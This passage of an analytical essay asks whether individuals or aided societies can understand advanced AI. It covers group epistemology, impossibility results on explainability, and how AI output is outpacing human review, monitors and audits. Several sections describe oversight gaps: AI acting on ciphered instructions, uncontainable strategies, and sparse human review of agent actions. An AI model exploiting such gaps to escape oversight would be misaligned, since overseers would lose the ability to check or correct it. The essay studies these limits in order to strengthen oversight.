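- a textbook theorem that is false as it stands in print, because a divisor is in the wrong one of its two conditions.

None of these was fatal. A specialist would probably supply the missing condition without noticing, but someone reading the books fifty years from now, with no specialist to ask, might be stuck for a long time.

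The Lean version took about seven months and runs to more than 994,000 lines. An earlier team under Georges Gonthier had needed six years for just one of the proof's main theorems. Nie and colleagues point out that fast construction doesn't by itself produce a concise or reusable library. By Zhu and colleagues' definition, those lines are only a resource until people can connect them with their own abilities. A mathematician who wants to know *why* there are exactly 26 exceptions would probably do better to ask Solomon than to read the Lean version.

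### Understanding or trust

Critics can accept all this history and still deny that the group understands anything. Each specialist understands a part and trusts others for the rest, and it isn't obvious that this gives the group an understanding of the whole.

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig refused to say that nobody knew the result, because much of modern science would then not be knowledge at all. So either a person can know something without having the evidence, if she has good reason to trust those who do, or only the group knows it.

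But knowledge is easier to pass on through trust than understanding is. If a reliable engineer tells you a bridge is unsafe, you know it is unsafe but don't yet understand why. Similarly, the 99 authors in Hardwig's example might all know the result while each understands only part of it.

Alexander Bird, in *Social Knowing* (2010), imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery and dies. Everyone who read the article also dies or forgets it, but years later another researcher finds it in an index. Bird thinks the discovery was part of scientific knowledge all along, because it was there for anyone who needed it. Jennifer Lackey, in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014), objects that knowledge is supposed to guide action, and nobody can act on something that nobody is aware of. Her objection seems even stronger for understanding, which involves being able to answer questions, since a forgotten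 article can't do that. Giere, in *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007), keeps the idea that people and equipment can work out an answer together, but holds that only the people know it.

In *Group understanding* (2019), Kenneth Boyd describes what he calls a deflationary account, on which a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. By that standard, mathematicians as a group don't understand the classification, since most of them use it as a black box. Boyd prefers an inflationary account, on which a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand.

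One way to choose is to ask what a group couldn't do if its members merely trusted one another. They could repeat the theorem, but they couldn't say what else would have to change if part of the proof changed. The people rewriting the classification can. They moved the line between odd and even because, under the old definition, a single awkward subgroup, however small, was enough to make a group count as odd. This affected results elsewhere in the proof, including two papers by Aschbacher on groups where e(G) = 3. Solomon expects the method of one paper to carry over fairly easily. The other is harder, though Capdeboscq and Chris Parker have a manuscript that overcomes one of the difficulties.

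So if understanding is the ability to explain and reason about something, the specialists have it collectively, at least while enough of them are alive. But the critics are right if understanding means seeing the whole thing at once, because a society doesn't see anything, however well it is organised.

How well a group can divide up an explanation also depends on its structure. In the Lean version, the last main theorem rests on some 30,000 definitions and theorems that the project added. Half of these depend on a chain of at most two others, so a person could study one without learning much else. But the theorem itself is at the end of a chain of 458. At one point, 19 levels in a row have exactly one item each, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the argument there follows a single line of reasoning. People can learn the short pieces separately, but somebody has to follow the long chain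 or trust those who did.

### The cost of pooling

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can add to it. He says each new generation can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. People who know narrower fields then need to work with more colleagues.

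Jones tested this on US inventors and their patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The chance that an inventor working alone would switch technical fields between patents fell by about 6% per decade, and team size grew by about 17% per decade. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), which covers Nobel Prize winners and other famous innovators, he estimated that people began to produce major ideas about eight years later at the end of the century than at its beginning.

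Jones also compared fields, and found more specialisation and larger teams where there was more earlier knowledge to absorb. Companies may have reorganised their laboratories, or become more generous about who gets credit for a patent, but a change across all fields wouldn't explain the differences between them.

Larger teams also have more connections to maintain. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of four has 6 and a team of eight has 28. The hundred or so mathematicians who wrote the classification formed about 4,950 pairs, most of whom are unlikely to have read each other's work. A plan like Gorenstein's makes this manageable by letting people ignore most of their colleagues, but it also allows a whole part of the project to stay unfinished without everyone noticing.

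A society can still understand more over time while each member understands a smaller share, but it has to devote more of its effort to training and coordination. Boudry and colleagues expect progress to become harder in this way. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who thought that every advance in science makes the next one harder and increases the need for division of labour.

### Two chess matches against the world

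In 1999 Kasparov played one game of chess over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had 24 hours to vote on each move, with advice from four young experts, and could use chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game.

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, did worse in 2025 against more than 143,000 people on Chess.com, who also voted on each move. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Chess.com expected Carlsen to win comfortably, but the crowd forced a draw on move 32 by giving check repeatedly. The site's fair-play rules forbid help from chess programs, although nobody could watch every player at home.

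Very few of the voters could have survived long against either champion alone, so pooling clearly improved their play. But the results measure performance, and votes can improve performance without improving anyone's understanding. Suppose each voter has a probability p of picking the better of two moves, independently of the others. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

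which is 0.648 when p is 0.6. With 101 such voters it is about 0.98, although each of them knows exactly as much about chess as before.

Real voters are not independent, and in the 1999 game against Kasparov this probably helped them. For most of the game, the vote went to the move recommended by Irina Krush, one of the four experts. She was 15, and she worked with other strong players who posted and debated analysis online. That group could explain why a move was good and what would follow from a different one, which is much closer to collective understanding than the vote is. A voter who chose Krush's move every day without following the analysis would have the same result against Kasparov.

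## The view that some AI behaviour is beyond individuals and societies alike

Some writers expect advanced AI to do things that nobody understands and that no group of people could come to understand by working together. By contrast, the people who voted for Irina Krush's moves without following her analysis were copying somebody who understood the position. These writers usually describe the limit as one on "humans", without making clear whether they mean one person or a society with libraries and computers.

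### Explanations that leave nothing out

The boldest claims of this kind come from a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, presents two impossibility results about advanced AI:

- *Unexplainability*: for certain decisions, nobody can provide an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
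- *Incomprehensibility*: for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess a mortgage applicant from a hundred facts about her, and refuses her the loan. The bank could give her all hundred facts and every number in the network, which would be accurate but no use to her. Or it could name the two facts that counted most. Yampolskiy objects that this shorter explanation isn't accurate, because the other 98 facts also contributed, and a network given only the top two might have produced a different result.

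To show that some decisions have no better explanation, he treats explaining as a form of compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, much as a program shrinks a file without losing any of it. No program can shrink every file. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits (noughts and ones), for example. To shorten one by more than 10 bits, a program has to replace it with a description of at most 89 bits, and the number of such descriptions is

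1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁸⁹ = 2⁹⁰ − 1.

Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the strings can have one this short.

The arithmetic is right, but it covers all strings, most of which are random, and the decisions people want from an AI needn't be random. A network learns by picking up regularities in its examples, and it does well on new cases only if they share those regularities. That is some reason to expect its good decisions to be among the compressible minority, though we can't tell from this how far anyone could compress them. When Yampolskiy says that an AI limited to explainable decisions would have to pass over the best ones, he assumes that the best decisions are often inexplicable, which is what he set out to prove.

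An explanation may also leave things out. Say the bank approves anyone who scores 600. The applicant's debts and missed payments leave her at 520, and the other 98 facts could add 50 points at most. Then her debts and missed payments fully explain the refusal, because nothing else about her could have reversed it. For an applicant at 590 they wouldn't. (In a real network the facts interact instead of simply adding up, so it is harder to establish that the rest couldn't matter.)

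Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the shortest exact description of a model must differ from the model on at least one input. But an explanation that is wrong on one input can still give people a good understanding. For example, the rule "every fourth year is a leap year" is wrong about 1900 and 2100 but right about every year in between, and somebody who knows only this rule understands most of how leap years work. A single error could be disastrous in a system that controls a reactor, and the theorem doesn't distinguish that error from a harmless one.

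Rao also points out that explaining one case can be far easier than explaining them all. If a model's output changes only gradually as its inputs change, a single number describes the output well enough in a small region around one applicant. Describing it this way for all possible applicants would mean dividing them into small regions and giving a number for each. Splitting each of a hundred facts about an applicant into just two ranges, high and low, produces 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰.

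### How long an explanation has to be

More recently, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour. Their only assumption about interpretability is that an interpretable explanation must be short. They then show that a completely faithful explanation of an AI that performs well in a complex environment cannot be short.

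Let x be a question, y the right answer, and Q(y|x) the probability that the AI gives y. Let b be the length in bits of a complete explanation of how the AI responds to x, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then

−log Q(y|x) + b + 2 log(b + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that is the same for every AI. The idea behind the proof is that anyone who has the complete explanation, plus a note saying which of the AI's likely answers is the right one, has a way of writing down y. The better the AI, the shorter the note. Together they can't be much shorter than the shortest way of writing down y that exists.

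The inequality requires a very long explanation only when the right output is itself long and hard to compress. A program can always just contain the answer, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. If a chatbot's answer is 300 words long, for example, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than that. Suzuki and Wang also say there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesise that no short program could handle language well, since nothing did before large language models.

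Their figures on the size of models are more daunting. A person reading English day and night at the average speed takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, which they consider extremely small by 2026 standards, holds 56 billion bits if each number takes 8 bits, so reading it would take 14 years. No one could memorise it, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

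These figures are for one reader. At the same rate, 2,500 people could read the model in about two days, but they would understand it no better, because none of them would know how to connect their own pages of numbers with anyone else's. The lack of any good way to divide the model into parts that mean something separately might therefore stop a society from understanding it. One person's reading speed can't, because a society can share the reading.

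Yampolskiy says the problem remains even if another AI asks for the explanation. If he is right, his first result applies to societies, but only because it applies to everything, including superintelligences. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations and instead explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Intelligence beyond the measured range

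Yampolskiy supports his second result with a different argument, because an explanation might exist and still be too difficult for people to understand. Citing the psychologist Leta Hollingworth's work on exceptionally gifted children, he argues that people can explain things to each other only across a limited "communication range". When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults talk about a seed and an egg, not DNA. The gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be even larger. Yampolskiy predicts that any concept requiring an IQ above about 250 will be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored that high.

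The claim that a concept requires an IQ of 250 uses IQ in a range where it has no clear meaning. A modern test ranks a person against others of the same age, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average. On the bell curve that the scoring assumes, about one person in 10²³ would reach it, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Nobody knows what someone at 250 could understand that someone at 160 couldn't, so the figure doesn't measure anything about the concept.

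IQ is also a property of individuals. Yampolskiy uses the phrase "by any human" to define incomprehensibility and makes the comparison with "the smartest human", so his argument as it stands doesn't mention societies. He could reply that a thousand five-year-olds would understand genetics no better than one. That seems true, and is probably the best reason to doubt that pooling always helps. But adults can read, do algebra and train one another for years, which five-year-olds can't yet do. The reply works only if adults lack something comparable that they couldn't gain by learning or by inventing notation, and Yampolskiy doesn't say what that might be.

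Yampolskiy suggests an analogy from the theory of computation. He thinks people would compare to superintelligence roughly as a machine with k internal states and no other memory compares to one with unlimited paper. The first machine can't reliably check that every opening bracket in a line has a closing one. Among lines that start with 0 to k opening brackets, there are k + 1 different openings, so at least two must leave the machine in the same state. If the same closing brackets then follow, it gives the same answer for both lines, even when one is balanced and the other isn't. The second machine avoids this mistake by keeping a tally.

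But people can use paper too. He concedes that people belong to the same class as the more powerful machines "theoretically, given infinite time", and claims only that they will fail in practice, so by his own account this is not a hard limit.

His last argument relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy admits that the correspondence needn't preserve what the decisions mean. Explaining why an AI made a decision is also different from proving that the decision was right. If the AI reached it by calculation, a record of the calculation explains why the AI made it, even if nobody can prove that it was right. An AI that reasons from the same axioms can't prove that either.

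One limit of this kind may also apply to societies. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) presents a theorem about comprehensibility that is meant to hold for any real-world entity, infallible or not. That presumably includes a society with computers, but it also includes an AI. The paper compares the result to the speed of light, a limit that never reduced support for building faster particle accelerators.

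### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know exactly what such a character would do, an author would have to be as clever as the character.

The page *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play at least as well by making them. Yampolskiy (2019) turns this into a short proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition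 smarter than any person.

The proof doesn't account for people using outside help. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy of it on an identical computer. She can then make the same decisions as Deep Blue without being as smart as it in any ordinary sense. The proof is more plausible for an unaided individual. One could define superintelligence as smarter than any aided society and repeat the proof, but a definition can't show that such a system will ever exist.

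People can be more confident about where a chess program's moves will lead than about what the moves will be. In a thought experiment on Arbital, an observer estimates, before each move, how likely the chess program Deep Blue is to make each available move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecasts for the next move are the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that the move has an advantage she missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it is a blunder.

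Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program less capable than people overall may still surprise them, because it searches among options they find hard to handle. In a small enough game, even superior intelligence gives no advantage. Anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can hold a perfect player to a draw, at least if the perfect player can't affect anything outside the game, for instance by offering a bystander money to punch its opponent.

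### The air conditioner

A chess move that nobody predicted may still make sense once it is played. Strong uncontainability involves more than this kind of unpredictability, because people would not expect the strategy to work even if they saw it beforehand.

The usual example is an observer in the tenth century (the eleventh, in Arbital's version) who wants to cool a house. He might think of running river water over the walls, and he would understand the idea if somebody else suggested it. But even an exact blueprint of an air conditioner would give him no reason to expect a cool house, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor. He may know that evaporation cools things, which is the first step: a liquid evaporates in a coil of pipe indoors and absorbs heat from the room. A motor then compresses the vapour, making it hotter than the air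 outside, so it gives up its heat there and turns back into a liquid. A valve lowers the pressure, and the cycle repeats.

This puzzlement has little to do with intelligence. The smartest person of the tenth century would have been equally puzzled by the drawing, and so would all the scholars of the time if they had met to discuss it. Unlike the argument from IQ, this one applies to a whole society, even with whatever aids it has at the time.

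In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy quotes the main arguments for and against strong uncontainability. One argument for it is that people only partly understand some domains. Human psychology is complicated, and the tricks people have found for exploiting it were often surprising, so there are probably others. Another argument is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the real laws of nature.

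However, people understand some domains well enough to rule out certain surprises from advanced AI. Chemists know ordinary reactions in such detail that they can be confident no mind, however clever, will use them to turn lead into gold. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens, is weak evidence against faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible, the absence of aliens would be even harder to explain, so AI probably won't discover a way to do it.

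Both replies rule out certain results but leave plenty of room for unfamiliar methods. Deep Blue's opponents knew all the rules of chess, and its moves could still surprise them. An AI could similarly do something unexpected in biology or finance without breaking any known law of physics. A much more capable AI therefore seems likely to have some strategies of this kind, though not in every domain.

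People might still understand such a strategy once somebody explained it. The definition allows for this, since it says only that they wouldn't expect the strategy to succeed unless they learned more background facts. In a few weeks, a patient teacher with a working machine could probably teach the tenth-century observer the few facts needed, but no teacher could explain the machine to a chimpanzee. Nobody knows whether people would be more like the observer or the chimpanzee. People could always simulate by hand a mind that does understand the strategy, but, like the woman who works out a word of Mandarin, they might not understand the result.

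The history of the air conditioner supports the comparison with the observer. People with the same brains as his eventually invented it, and millions now understand it. A pessimist can object that this took about a thousand years. Such a delay matters to any society that has to respond to an AI this week, but anyone who makes this objection accepts that the obstacle was ignorance and not the human mind. The thousand-year figure also overstates the difficulty. Robert Boyle published his law on the pressure and volume of gases in 1662, and Willis Carrier designed the first modern air conditioner in 1902, so people completed the decisive part in about 240 years without anyone to tell them the answer.

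### Twenty watts

If there is a lasting obstacle to understanding advanced AI, it may be the human brain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that human cognition, "even in groups, and with the assistance of technology", depends centrally on an organ with very specific limits. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. A computer can be the size of a warehouse, its clock can tick some ten million times faster than a neuron fires, and its optical signals can travel about a million times faster than those in a nerve.

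Organisations are much more capable than individuals at some things, Carlsmith says, especially tasks that people can do in parallel, but human abilities still constrain them. A formula due to the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives an idea of how much. If a share s of a job has to go through one head, n people can do it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one person. If s is 5%, a thousand people are a little under 20 times as fast, and a million people are still under 20 times as fast.

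Carlsmith makes a good case that minds much better than human ones are possible. This doesn't imply that people couldn't understand what such minds do, and he doesn't claim it does. Amdahl's formula concerns how quickly a group does a job, and a slow group may still finish. The brain would limit *what* a society can understand only if some explanations had a step that was too big for any one person to grasp and couldn't be broken into smaller ones.

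Xiu Li, a researcher at ByteDance, tries to calculate the size of the biggest step. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, begins with Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is a constant of nature. An observer with a limited power supply can therefore erase only so many bits in a given time. Li proposes that the observer can take in a change as a single meaningful step only if its shortest description is no longer than

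B ≈ P·Δt / (k_B·T·ln 2),

where P is the observer's maximum power and Δt the time available. Everything within this bound lies inside the observer's "intelligence horizon". For a superintelligence with a far larger B, the movements of a trillion molecules might be one simple fact. A human would see only an opaque process, and could check the machine's results without ever knowing the reasons for them. Li's example is AlphaGo's move 37, a celebrated surprise in the game of Go.

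At body temperature, erasing a bit takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could erase at most roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits each second. That is over a hundred billion times the number of bits in the 56-billion-bit model that would take somebody 14 years to read. If energy were what limited human understanding, people could take in the whole model at a glance. They can't, so something much more restrictive than thermodynamics must limit them.

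The formula also probably does not follow from the physics. A few lines of code can compute a trillion digits of pi, which takes a great deal of energy despite the very short description. Li presents the bound as a postulate, and readers would need a further reason to accept it.

Even if the bound were right, people could still understand something that exceeds it by working through small steps. Li argues that bounded minds need language because it lets them build arbitrarily complex structures out of small parts, each within the bound. In a related way, people can predict how a gas will expand by using its pressure and temperature and ignoring nearly everything else about it, even though they can't follow its molecules. Li thinks this fails when a machine's strategy is "algorithmically irreducible", meaning that no chain of steps small enough for a person to follow leads to it. That may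 happen, but Li doesn't prove that it does, even for move 37.

Li concludes that as an AI's predictions approach the best possible, the AI must become less interpretable "for a fixed observer". An aided society isn't obviously a fixed observer, because in Li's formula B doubles if the time doubles, and it grows with power. The brains of 8 billion people together run on about 160 billion watts, not counting the power their computers use. New instruments and notation can also reduce a long argument to a single step.

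Each member's brain stays roughly fixed, so Li's conclusion could apply to a society if understanding has to happen within one person. But if a society can understand something collectively, as specialists together understand the classification of finite simple groups, it changes as it learns, and a limit on any one observer doesn't determine what the society can understand.

### What would put something beyond an aided society

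An argument that some AI behaviour is beyond societies would have to rule out good-enough explanations as well as perfect ones. Some things resist even rough explanation. Suppose someone lists all 1,048,576 possible sets of answers to twenty yes-or-no questions and tosses a coin to label each set yes or no. Any given rule has a chance of less than about 1 in 2¹⁸⁹⁰⁰⁰ of matching three quarters of this table. Fewer than 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰¹ rules fit in 180,000 bits, or about 5,500 words, so almost certainly no explanation of that length gets even three quarters of the table right.

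But an AI, like a society, could only store the table, not understand it. AI behaviour would be beyond human understanding only if it relied on some structure that the AI can use and people can't.

Encryption comes closer to putting an AI's behaviour beyond a whole society. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need some ten trillion years to try them all. If an AI acted on instructions in such a cipher, its behaviour would have a short explanation that no society could realistically find by trying keys. But anyone who learned the key could decode the instructions on a laptop, so the society would lack the key rather than the ability to understand the instructions.

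To meet the stricter standard, the behaviour would have to stay opaque even after someone had supplied the missing facts. The burden of proof is on whoever asserts the limit, so they would also have to show that people couldn't divide the explanation into parts that individuals could learn, and that no future instrument or notation would change this. None of the arguments from compression, IQ, air conditioners or energy does all of that. We can't conclude from this that no such behaviour exists, because people might be unable to recognise a convincing example if they had one.

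A society could also fail for good without any of this, by being too slow. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) observes that people may need to solve certain problems to keep the conditions in which they can solve problems at all. If they take too long over one of these problems, they will never solve it, even if they could have done so with more time.

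## The view that time and attention run out before ability does

People could fail to understand advanced AI even if they were able to understand any single thing it did. A competent engineer with a free month could perhaps work out why an AI system wrote a program the way it did. But by then the system would have written thousands more, and its developer might have replaced it. This is a soft limit, like Boudry and colleagues' swamp, except that the amount left to understand keeps growing.

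In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that the volume of AI output risks overwhelming human oversight long before AI can produce anything that experts couldn't understand.

People can fall behind in this way even while learning more every year. Suppose they can study everything AI produces this year, but its output doubles annually while the amount they can study grows by 10% a year. After five years they can study 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6 times as much as they do now, but this is only (1.1/2)⁵ ≈ 5% of that year's output. How much this matters depends on what is in the other 95%.

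Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss university, warned about the pace of AI in *A narrowing window to understand AI*, published in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, they say that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that people's understanding of AI is shrinking while AI's understanding of people grows.

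As AI designs more AI, people lose understanding they used to get without extra work. An engineer who makes a design choice usually knows why she made it, but if a machine makes the choice, she has to find out the reason afterwards.

The claim that understanding is *shrinking* is stronger than the arithmetic above, in which only the share falls, but there is some evidence for it, at least in programming. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't save them much time.

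In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The answers don't show whether respondents expected people to lack time or ability.

### How much there is to read

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses most. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the figure. Assume that each agent writes 20 tokens a second, a token being a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long. Together they write

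30,000 × 20 × 86,400 ≈ 52 billion tokens a day.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. Reading everything the agents write would therefore take about 324,000 full-time readers, or about 450,000 if the readers had weekends off, because the agents also run on weekends.

The rate of 20 tokens a second is a guess, so we should also consider rates of 2 and 200.

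| Tokens per second, per agent | Tokens per day | Readers needed for everything | Readers needed for a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 billion | 32,400 | 324 |
| 20 | 52 billion | 324,000 | 3,240 |
| 200 | 518 billion | 3.24 million | 32,400 |

No individual could do this under any of these assumptions. A large society could if it wanted to badly enough, though that would cover only one platform at one company. The obstacle is the time and attention required, and few people would want the job.

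Anthropic has machines do nearly all of this screening. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it screened more than a billion decisions. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to about 21,000 that month. Screening every decision by hand, at ten seconds each, would have required about 11,000 people.

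A second automated system checks the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. At an hour each, reviewing them would take a little more than one full-time job. Whether these are the right 50 depends on how far people can trust AI systems to read the records for them.

Reading the text is also not enough to understand it. A speed of 250 words a minute suits easy prose, but a computer program takes much longer. A reader who has followed one agent all day doesn't know what the other 29,999 did, or whether their work conflicts with what she read. To find out, the readers would have to talk to each other, and 324,000 people form about 52 billion pairs.

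However, people can often understand something without reading all of it. If ten thousand agents make the same change for the same reason, a person can study it once. The estimate of 324,000 readers is probably too high for repetitive work and too low for intricate work, and we can't tell from the number of agents alone which kind they are doing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one experiment in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours and closed 97% of the performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At 20 tokens a second, the agents would have written about 58 million tokens, which would take one person 360 working days to read. The researchers could learn the score without reading any of it, but they couldn't tell from the score why the agents' method worked.

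### What happens to human review

Programmers leave unusually good records of who looked at what. Before a change goes into a shared program, its author normally submits it as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and can comment on, approve or reject.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company reached that target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's work before and after adopting AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a control.

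Total volume grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People reviewed more pull requests after the change, although the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the change, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. By the end, that 100 had grown to about 310, of which people reviewed roughly 211 and skipped 99. They were reviewing more than twice as many as before and skipping nine times as many. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but the number she approved without comment about doubled.

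The effect on quality is harder to judge. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues see no sudden drop in quality, though they warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers also gave AI-written changes about 9% more comments than similar changes by the same author, so they weren't simply approving them without scrutiny. But working code is weak evidence of understanding, because a program can run well for years without anyone knowing how it works.

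The pace of AI releases also limited the study. Three new versions of Claude came out between September 2025 and February 2026, and He and colleagues couldn't tell how much each had contributed, because developers were using AI more every month anyway. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. They had this difficulty even with 28 months of records from a company that was keen to cooperate, which is more than most people who study AI can expect.

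Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public AI projects belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Other people still reviewed around 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 rate on those changes and to 36% on changes made with AI.

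A crude multiplication is instructive. Nearly three times the code with 36 to 46% of the comments per line comes to between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments as before. The figures come from slightly different sets of changes, so this is only rough, but it suggests that people have about the same amount of attention as in 2024 and spread it over three times as much code. (Better code would also need fewer comments, and Bodkin and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive.)

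Engineers at Anthropic now ship about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read all the code, including the code that adds little.

Many reviewers have turned to AI for help. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The interviews suggest that people adopt AI review because they have so many changes to review, but the results don't show that AI solves this problem. Also, 89% check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which adds to their reading.

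People who use Claude to write programs make a similar trade. According to CFA UK's summary, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the system act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. The figures fit either of two explanations: experienced users may have learned where to look, or they may have got used to not looking until something goes wrong.

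### Sampling, summaries and standards

An obvious reply is that societies have never read everything. Tax offices, for example, audit only some returns, rely on summaries of the rest, and make people fill in standard forms.

Sampling works much better than the reading load suggests. If a fraction f of all items is faulty, a random sample of n items contains at least one faulty item with probability

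1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The formula doesn't include the total number of items, which matters a little only if the sample is a large part of the whole. Bodkin and colleagues use this to plan what they call comprehension audits, in which independent experts pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If a team couldn't explain a quarter of its work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece it couldn't explain, whether it had produced a thousand pieces or a million. If it couldn't explain 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits.

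A society can find out with fairly few audits whether its experts are generally losing their understanding of AI's work, but rare, dangerous flaws are much harder to find. If one piece of work in 10,000 has such a flaw, auditors must check about 23,000 pieces to have a 90% chance of including even one that is flawed, and they still have to recognise the flaw.

A team passes the audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues if at least one member can explain each important aspect, even if no one can explain them all. This is close to collective understanding as Zhu and colleagues define it. But the audits don't require anyone to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, beyond what the industry already knows, so a company could pass every audit and still understand its own models no better than anyone else does. Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a pilot, since nobody yet has real-world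 experience with such audits.

Summaries have a different weakness. Fitting a day's 52 billion tokens into one person's daily reading means shortening them by a factor of 324,000. If each round of summarising cuts the text to a tenth, this takes between five and six rounds, and in each one someone or something decides what to leave out. The final reader can question what is in the summary she receives, but she doesn't know what to ask about material cut in earlier rounds.

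Standards let people understand a part once and then use it everywhere. They also let a society certify the people in charge, as it does with the operators of nuclear plants. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such schemes cover machines whose theoretical principles are well understood, and that the principles of AI systems are not yet. Standards also work best when designs stay the same for a while. AI designs may be changing too fast for that, since three new versions of Claude came out in six months.

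### Slowing down

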